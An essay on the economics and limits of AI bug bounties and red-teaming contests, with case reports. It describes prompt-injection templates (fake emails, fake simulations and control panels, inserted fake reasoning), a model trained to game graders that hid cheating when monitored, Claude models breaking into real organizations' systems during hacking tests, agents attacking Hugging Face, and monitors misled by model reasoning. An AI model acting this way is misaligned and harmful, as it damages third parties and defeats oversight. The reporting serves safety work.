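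OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports that were awaiting a decision. It also promised to make up the difference on rewards it had paid in the 30 days before the announcement.

The increase doesn't appear to cover safety reports. OpenAI described it as a change to the security bounty. The maximum reward for a safety report is now a quarter of the base reward for a critical flaw in a core product.

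### A fee for each report or a prize for the first success

OpenAI's public bounties pay a fee for each valid report, as do Google's and Microsoft's. OpenAI's biology contests and Anthropic's February 2025 demo instead offered a prize to the first person who succeeded.

Fees reward steady work, because a researcher can find a small flaw, get paid and look for another. Researchers still race to report each flaw first, but whoever loses can move on to a different one. The main danger is that researchers will favour quantity over severity. Severity scales are meant to prevent this by paying much more for serious findings. GitHub's public bounty now pays $10,000 for a critical flaw and $250 for a minor one, so hunting for critical flaws makes financial sense there only if finding one takes less than 40 times as long as finding a minor one.

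A prize concentrates effort on one hard goal, which suits a company that wants to know whether anybody can defeat its safeguards and doesn't much care about minor weaknesses. The company pays little or nothing if everyone fails, so entrants risk working for little or no pay. Suppose 50 equally skilled people compete for $50,000 and there is an even chance that one of them will win. Each can expect $500 on average, or $12.50 an hour for a 40-hour week.

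A first-success prize also gives later finders little reason to report their jailbreaks. If three researchers had each found a different universal jailbreak in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the company would have had three vulnerabilities to fix, but only the first researcher to succeed would have been sure of a reward. Any reward for the other two would have been at OpenAI's discretion.

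Anthropic's 2024 contest paid for partial results. It paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour based on Anthropic's central estimate of the time participants spent, with a range of roughly $13 to $29 because the hours are uncertain. The rules of OpenAI's GPT-5 contest would not have guaranteed any payment for the same results.

### What the work pays by the hour

Anthropic paid $55,000 in the February 2025 demo for about 3,700 hours of work, or roughly $15 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $16.50. All of the money went to the four successful entrants. If each of them worked the 50 hours Anthropic estimated, they made about $275 an hour and the other entrants worked about 3,500 hours unpaid.

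The $15 figure is better understood as Anthropic's cost than as a wage. Anthropic didn't announce a prize until the third day, so some participants were there for the challenge. A skilled entrant could reasonably have expected more. For example, a 10% chance of winning $20,000 for 50 hours of work has an expected value of $40 an hour.

Hourly pay also falls as safeguards improve, unless rewards rise in proportion. Universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's original classifiers took an average of 27 hours, which would pay about $930 an hour at the $25,000 maximum. The newest system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack. If finding a universal jailbreak takes that long, even the later $35,000 maximum pays only about $20 an hour for somebody certain to succeed.

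The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's biology prize. A consultant who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere would break even after 500 hours if success were certain, or after 50 hours with a 10% chance of success. The prize is a reasonable return on an easy jailbreak, but OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to make jailbreaks hard to find.

### How AI tools change the economics

AI has made bug reports much easier to produce, but somebody still has to check them. *We built a hackbot* (2026) describes bounty hunters' plan to turn the AI tools they already used into a single autonomous system that would run in the cloud and work through a list of bounty targets one by one. Some agents would map each target and inspect its logic, and others would validate the findings, combine bugs and write the reports.

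A system of this kind could find real flaws if used carefully, but the problem for the companies is that careless use can also make money. Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and one in 100 earns $500. Sending 1,000 reports then costs $1,000 and brings in $5,000. If staff need 20 minutes to review each report, the company spends about 333 hours to learn of ten minor flaws. No human would write reports by hand at those odds, because each would earn $5 on average.

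GitHub has changed its rules twice in response. It first asked for a working demonstration of harm with every report and replaced cash with merchandise for low-risk findings that led to a fix. GitHub said researchers could use AI if they checked the output before submitting it. It also said some other bounty programmes had shut down because of the volume of reports.

The larger change, which took effect on July 27, 2026, cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level, and the reward for a critical flaw fell from $20,000–$30,000 or more to a fixed $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The highest rewards moved to an invitation-only programme that pays $1,000 for a minor flaw and at least $30,000 for a critical one. Researchers qualify with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low (GitHub,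 2026). Those without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions to the public programme.

Limiting submissions probably deters careless reports more effectively than lowering rewards. Halving the reward in the example above would still leave the careless sender a $1,500 profit, while a limit of four reports would reduce the sender's expected earnings to about $10. The lower public rates mostly hurt capable newcomers, who receive $10,000 for a critical flaw that would earn an established researcher $30,000.

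They also give researchers a reason to delay reports. A newcomer who finds two critical flaws could report one, qualify for the private programme and hold back the other until the higher rate applies, leaving that flaw open in the meantime. GitHub could avoid this by paying the private rate for the finding that qualifies a researcher for the programme.

Google's pause on open-source product reports went further than GitHub's limits. But when Google cut its standard Chrome rewards, it also raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. OpenAI's November increase and GitHub's private programme similarly direct more of the money to serious or well-documented findings.

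Ending payments for minor flaws makes sense if companies can find the easy ones themselves. OpenAI's engineers already use its models for this, so it has little reason to pay an outsider to run a similar model over the same code. Outsiders are worth paying when they contribute something the company's own tools would miss. But a company that stops paying for minor flaws needs to run those tools, because outsiders will have less reason to look.

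### The $6,500 intrusion

In September 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The Hacker News reported that they started with a bug in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum and then exploited a weakness in OpenAI's login system. They reached internal systems in under 72 hours, according to *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026).

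To prove they had access, the researchers got an employee's Codex to propose a change in OpenAI's internal code repository. They say they didn't explore further. One of them wrote on X that OpenAI fixed the login flaw about 14 hours after their first submission and awarded them $6,500 (quoted in Kanchwala, 2026, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*). Discourse, which makes the forum software, had its own fix ready two days after receiving a separate report.

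The team spent just under $3,000 on Claude, which left about $3,500 for three people. If they worked eight hours a day for three days, each made about $49 an hour. That isn't terrible pay for a few days' work, but it is a small reward for access to a leading AI company's internal code.

Scope may partly explain the low figure. The forum was outside OpenAI's bounty, so OpenAI may have paid only for the login flaw. That is a reasonable way to run a bounty, but it makes the reward a poor measure of danger, since an attacker could use the whole route regardless of scope. The award was also too old for OpenAI's November promise to top up recent rewards, which went back only 30 days. The researcher had announced the $6,500 award on September 18.

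### Whether the rewards are too low

A bounty can be smaller than the damage it prevents and still attract enough good researchers. Hacktron's finding could have cost OpenAI vastly more than $6,500 if criminals had made it first, which makes it easy to argue for higher rewards. But many researchers will search for flaws even if the reward is less than an attacker would pay, because they don't intend to sell to one.

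Researchers also get things other than money. A public account of a serious finding can bring clients, job offers and invitations to private programmes. For Hacktron, a security company, the press coverage was probably worth more than the reward. GitHub offers members of its private programme faster responses and closer contact with its engineers, and argues that good relationships depend on "more than a pay table". GitHub has an interest in saying so, since it sets the pay. But it also pays those researchers three to four times its public rates, so it apparently doesn't expect access alone to be enough.

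Some people put publication ahead of money. In 2025, *OpenAI – vulnerability responsible disclosure*, by a pseudonymous researcher called requilence, described a flaw that let users see parts of other people's chats. requilence reported it directly to OpenAI rather than through the bounty programme, believing that the programme's confidentiality terms would prevent publication even after a fix. That objection now applies mainly to the biology bounty.

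Low pay is easier to defend in a public security bounty than in a private jailbreak contest, because contest participants can't count on publishing and will probably earn nothing. If OpenAI wants skilled people to take part in such a contest, it needs to offer more money or more certainty.

Guaranteed pay would probably help more than a larger prize. OpenAI already funds some security research before it produces results. By March 2025, its cybersecurity grant programme had funded 28 projects from more than a thousand applications, and it had begun giving smaller grants of API credits for quick experiments. OpenAI could similarly pay biology testers for their time. Paying 50 vetted researchers $50 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $100,000, twice the current prize. Even if nobody broke the safeguards, OpenAI would know that skilled researchers had spent 2,000 hours trying.

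OpenAI should raise the Safety Bug Bounty's maximum reward to $30,000 for attacks that seriously harm users. The programme's main competitors for researchers' time are Google's and Microsoft's AI bounties and OpenAI's own security bounty, and all three offer more for similar attacks on agents. The increase would remove most of the gap and cost little, since few reports would qualify.

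## What paid outside testers find and what they miss

Large groups of outside testers are very good at getting an AI product to break a specific rule. In two recent competitions, they found thousands of working attacks, including at least one against every model they tried. They rarely find harms that take weeks to develop, and they have almost no chance of finding faults in company systems that they can't see.

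### What large crowds find

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a month-long competition in which people attacked AI agents. Each agent worked in a simulated setting with rules to follow. One played a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to make it reveal another patient's file. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants got every model to fail in every way the organizers had specified.

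Gray Swan followed this in late 2025 with a three-week competition limited to prompt injection, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. For example, a fake marketing email told an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

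| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates don't rule out progress by agents, because the later competition used newer models and set attackers a harder task. The average also combines very different results for individual models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which are now old models.

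The 2025 results support the decision by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to pay for reports of prompt injection. Zou and colleagues measured success per user session, which gives higher figures than counting attempts. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was to make an agent take a forbidden action, the figures were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for hidden ones.

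Even a 0.5% success rate is worrying for a widely used agent. If attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 500 injections would have about a 92% chance of at least one success. But a real attacker would probably succeed less often than the participants, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

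The organizers paid about $3 in prizes per successful attack in the first competition and $5 in the second, far less than the $591 average that OpenAI's security bounty was paying in early 2026. But many of the attacks were near-copies of each other, and Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. The near-copies may partly explain why the number of successes rose steadily until the end, since a participant with one working template could keep making small changes to it.

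Crowds have attacked AI models in public since at least 2023, when the DEF CON hacker conference hosted a chatbot exercise. Dziemian and colleagues list the DEF CON challenges among the human efforts that have together produced millions of attacks. Newer competitions test what agents do as well as what chatbots write. Gray Swan repeated its prompt injection contest several times up to August 2026.

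Gray Swan's latest project, a three-week public programme, is closer to an ordinary bug bounty. It offers large prizes for prompt injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer co-sponsoring the programme, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Companies should learn more from attacks on real products than from attacks on simulated ones, because a simulation may leave out some of a product's defences or flaws.

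### What separates the best testers

A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the late 2025 results. One participant used the most widely useful template, telling the agent that it was inside a simulation and giving it a fake control panel. That participant submitted all 63 successful versions, which together beat nine models in 21 scenarios. Three other participants each found a different template that worked in at least five scenarios.

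Choosing the right technique seems to have mattered less. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attacks into 27 techniques. The most successful was to insert fake reasoning, so that the agent would treat a harmful action as one it had already reasoned through. It worked 4.3% of the time, only slightly above the overall average. The best participants probably stood out for how they worded attacks and how well they adapted them to new settings.

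Attacks that beat well-defended models were also the most valuable. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company therefore has good reason to pay much more for attacks on its strongest safeguards, since it can learn more from a few of these than from hundreds of attacks on weak ones.

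Automated attackers can make as many attempts as a crowd of testers without recruiting anyone. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated system to test Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests. The system made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and a majority of three AI judges had to confirm each success. Software is well suited to making this many attempts and to repeating known methods on each new model. People may remain better at inventing methods, but perhaps not for long, since Anthropic's automated system has already beaten human participants in most of one set of tests.

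### What "nobody broke it" proves

None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first contest found a universal jailbreak. If each had the same chance, p, of finding one and they worked independently, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − p)^183. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%, which is therefore the upper bound on p with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of people who failed gives nearly the same answer.

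With an upper bound of 1.6%, as many as one in 61 people with similar skills and time could still attack successfully, which isn't very reassuring for a product with millions of users.

In the open demo in February 2025, one of 339 entrants found a universal jailbreak. If participants in the first contest had the same success rate, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 of them failed. We therefore can't tell from the first result whether that system was unbreakable or as breakable as the demo.

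The rate from the demo is very uncertain because it comes from a single success. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 61. At the low end, the first contest would have had a 99% chance of ending without a universal jailbreak, and at the high end only a 5% chance.

The first system looks slightly better when the two are compared by hours worked. Participants in the demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and Anthropic says the first contest involved more than 3,000 hours of work. At the demo's rate, testers would have found no universal jailbreak about 44% of the time in 3,000 hours, and about 28% of the time in 4,720 hours, the central estimate in Anthropic's paper. These probabilities are far too high to show that the first system was stronger.

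These calculations also rest on assumptions that don't hold, because the two contests tested different systems with different lists of questions. Anthropic counted participants differently in each, and the demo's success rate would be lower if it included everyone who gave up on the first question.

Participants' attempts also aren't independent, because jailbreakers read the same forums and try the same tricks. If one person fails, others using the same method will probably fail too. If the 183 participants tried only 20 distinct approaches, the upper bound on the chance that any one approach would work rises from 1.6% to about 14%.

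Differences in skill matter even more. Suppose only five of the 183 were skilled enough to have any realistic chance. Their five failures would be compatible with each having had a 45% chance of success. This example is extreme but not absurd, given how much a few participants contributed to Gray Swan's results.

A company that announces that nobody broke its system should publish more than the number of participants and their total hours. It should also say how long its best testers spent trying and give some evidence of their skill, such as past successes against similar systems.

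### Harms over weeks or across many accounts

Contest judges usually assess one answer or one action. In the late 2025 competition, the attacker and the agent each had a single turn. Judges can detect the theft of a file this way, but not harm that builds up slowly.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot every night that he suspects his neighbours are spying on him. Each reply is mildly sympathetic, and a reviewer reading any one of them would find little wrong. After six weeks he has stopped leaving the house. A tester could act out the same conversations, but that wouldn't show that the chatbot had made anybody ill.

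Proving an effect like this takes a larger study than anyone would run in the hope of winning a $7,500 bounty. If heavy use of a chatbot raised the share of people with a serious problem from 1% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers who can use a company's own data have a better chance. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude, with access to aggregate usage data. Such studies can't establish causes, but they could show whether a worrying pattern is common enough to justify a proper trial.

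Other harms are spread across several accounts. A fraud gang might use one account to translate letters, another to tidy a list of phone numbers and a third to write a call script. Each request looks ordinary, and only the company can see that the accounts share a payment card. Bounty participants have no lawful way to look at other people's accounts, and every programme's rules rightly forbid it.

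Anthropic looks for this kind of misuse itself. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, which describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic argues that AI's ability to write exploits gets too much attention. It considers the bigger problem to be that AI lets attackers work faster and with fewer people at every stage of an attack. Anthropic also blocked attempts to use Claude for surveillance and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026).

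Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is far more than any bounty could handle. Outsiders can't tell from the total how many of the accounts were dangerous or how many dangerous ones Anthropic missed. They can still test the controls, because OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for ways to evade a ban, but they can't find out who else is using the same method.

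### Unreleased models and hidden goals

Standing bounties cover products that the public can use, but some of the most capable models never become products. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which it uses internally and doesn't plan to release. Anthropic describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. On a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

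Keeping a model private protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. The remaining risk is that the model does damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging safety research or leaving weaknesses in important code. A jailbreak contest wouldn't check for that risk even if Anthropic let outsiders test the model.

Companies can let outsiders test unreleased models. Several models in the spring 2025 competition weren't yet public, and outsiders attacked Fable 5's classifiers before its launch. This works for a model that will soon be on sale. A company is much less likely to let a crowd use a model it built for its own research, so private evaluators are the more realistic option there.

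Hidden goals are harder to find than jailbreaks because the model may behave well whenever a situation looks like a test. Anthropic studied this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to seek high scores from whatever graded it. When researchers described an impossible coding task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less. Its written reasoning often showed that it held back because the test called for honesty. When researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done.

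The same model seemed fairly normal when there was no sign of a grader. A bounty participant who chatted with it would probably have found nothing to report. Anyone who caught it cheating might not have been able to repeat the result, and would have struggled to meet a rule like OpenAI's 50% threshold. Researchers could identify the problem because they knew how they had trained the model and could compare it with the version before that training.

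This artificial experiment suggests that people looking for a secret goal in a model need access to its training and internal workings, which bounty participants don't get. It isn't evidence that any released model has such a goal.

### The biology filters that Anthropic left off

Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access to Claude through these platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with it.

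Anthropic relied on vendors to vet its outside testers. It later admitted that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about, and that such an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of them.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged, so Anthropic's reviewers could find dangerous conversations only by going back to the original transcripts.

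Anthropic eventually had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in those 11 months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. These are small numbers out of 133 million exchanges, but they depend on how well Sonnet 5 recognizes dangerous biology.

An ordinary bounty participant couldn't have found the fault, because it didn't affect the public version of Claude. A contractor might have found it by noticing that Claude answered a biology question on the contractor platform but not on the public website. A simple daily check would have been more reliable. Staff could send every platform a question that the classifiers should always block, and investigate any platform that doesn't block it.

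thezvi thinks that Anthropic is right to worry most about similar mistakes that it hasn't yet found. Anthropic also disclosed that a few contractors had found a way to get unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model. In both cases, people could use the model without having to defeat the classifiers at all.

### Claude's break-ins during safety tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems.

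In each test, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took login details and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python packages, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

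Bounty participants could not have found these incidents, because the tests ran on private machines and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that protect its public models. The incidents were also rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic's first search was incomplete too. The office of US Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't said whether the three incidents were the only ones. While collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

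In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. It revised that explanation after a closer investigation, saying it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in its transcript and added evidence that the targets were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

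Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a way that justified finishing its task. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed such serious behaviour, partly because it had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

Anthropic easily reproduced the behaviour once it built such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of simulated runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The incidents were rare because the circumstances were unusual, and outside testers might well have found the problem if given the right scenario.

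### Which methods fill the gaps

| What bounties miss | Who is best placed to find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm over weeks of use | Researchers with usage data or long-term studies | Slow, and often dependent on the company's cooperation |
| Misuse across many accounts | The company's monitoring team | Outsiders can't easily check its work |
| Dangerous behaviour in unreleased models | Outside evaluators with private access | The company decides what they see |
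| Hidden goals | Researchers with access to training and the model's internals | The methods are still unreliable |
| Faults in the company's operations | Internal auditors, alerted by other companies' incidents | Companies may not look, or may not publish what they find |

Internal monitoring has the broadest coverage, but it fails if the company stops keeping records or doesn't act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when their normal tools didn't work. The training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

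A model's reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that new monitors that read this reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. Other monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Companies therefore need monitors that give more weight to a model's actions than to its explanation of them.

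Outside evaluators with good access can correct a company's account. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had thought one or two were responsible. No bounty participant could have counted them, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

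Deeper access also helps with jailbreaks. Based on Anthropic's August report, thezvi concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attack came to succeeding. Anthropic says that working with the same testers over a long period let them find more complex flaws than a single evaluation would.

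The quality of an outside review depends on its terms, including what reviewers can see and publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could redact or veto what they wrote, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers received additional private material and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's agreement for investigating the break-ins is broader and includes access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

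Outside evaluators can also create security risks. Claude reached the internet through Irregular's test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online while the AI Security Institute was testing it with internet access deliberately enabled. An outside group that tests a powerful model without its usual safeguards needs security about as strong as the developer's.

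Incident reports can help other companies find problems they didn't know they had. Anthropic's oldest break-in dated from January, but Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish as much as it did. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on using the same faulty tests. This is a strong argument for requiring companies to report serious incidents at least to a government body and to other developers.

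### Where a bounty works better

A bounty is still better for finding attacks that a stranger could make on a live product. The company doesn't have to guess who will succeed, and it pays only for results. Its own staff know how the safeguards are supposed to work and may not think to try an unusual approach that gets around them. Gray Swan's competitions suggest that, at least for prompt injection, a large group open to anyone will include a few people who find such approaches and can reuse them on many products.

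Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. Even if it succeeds, outside testers will still be useful for checking whether the internal team is as good as the company thinks.

Bounties can also help after an internal review has found a new kind of problem. Anthropic now has a simulated exercise that reproduces the Mythos 5 break-in. It could give outside researchers that exercise, sealed off from the internet, and pay for variations that make newer models behave dangerously. A crowd suits this work because each participant can try different instructions and a judge can easily see whether the model attacked something it shouldn't have.

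Companies could also offer bounties to people who already have inside access. A reward for reporting missing safeguards would have given 50,000 contractors a reason to tell Anthropic that its biology filters were off. Anthropic would have had to make sure they didn't lose their jobs for raising the issue, but it might have learned of the fault months earlier.
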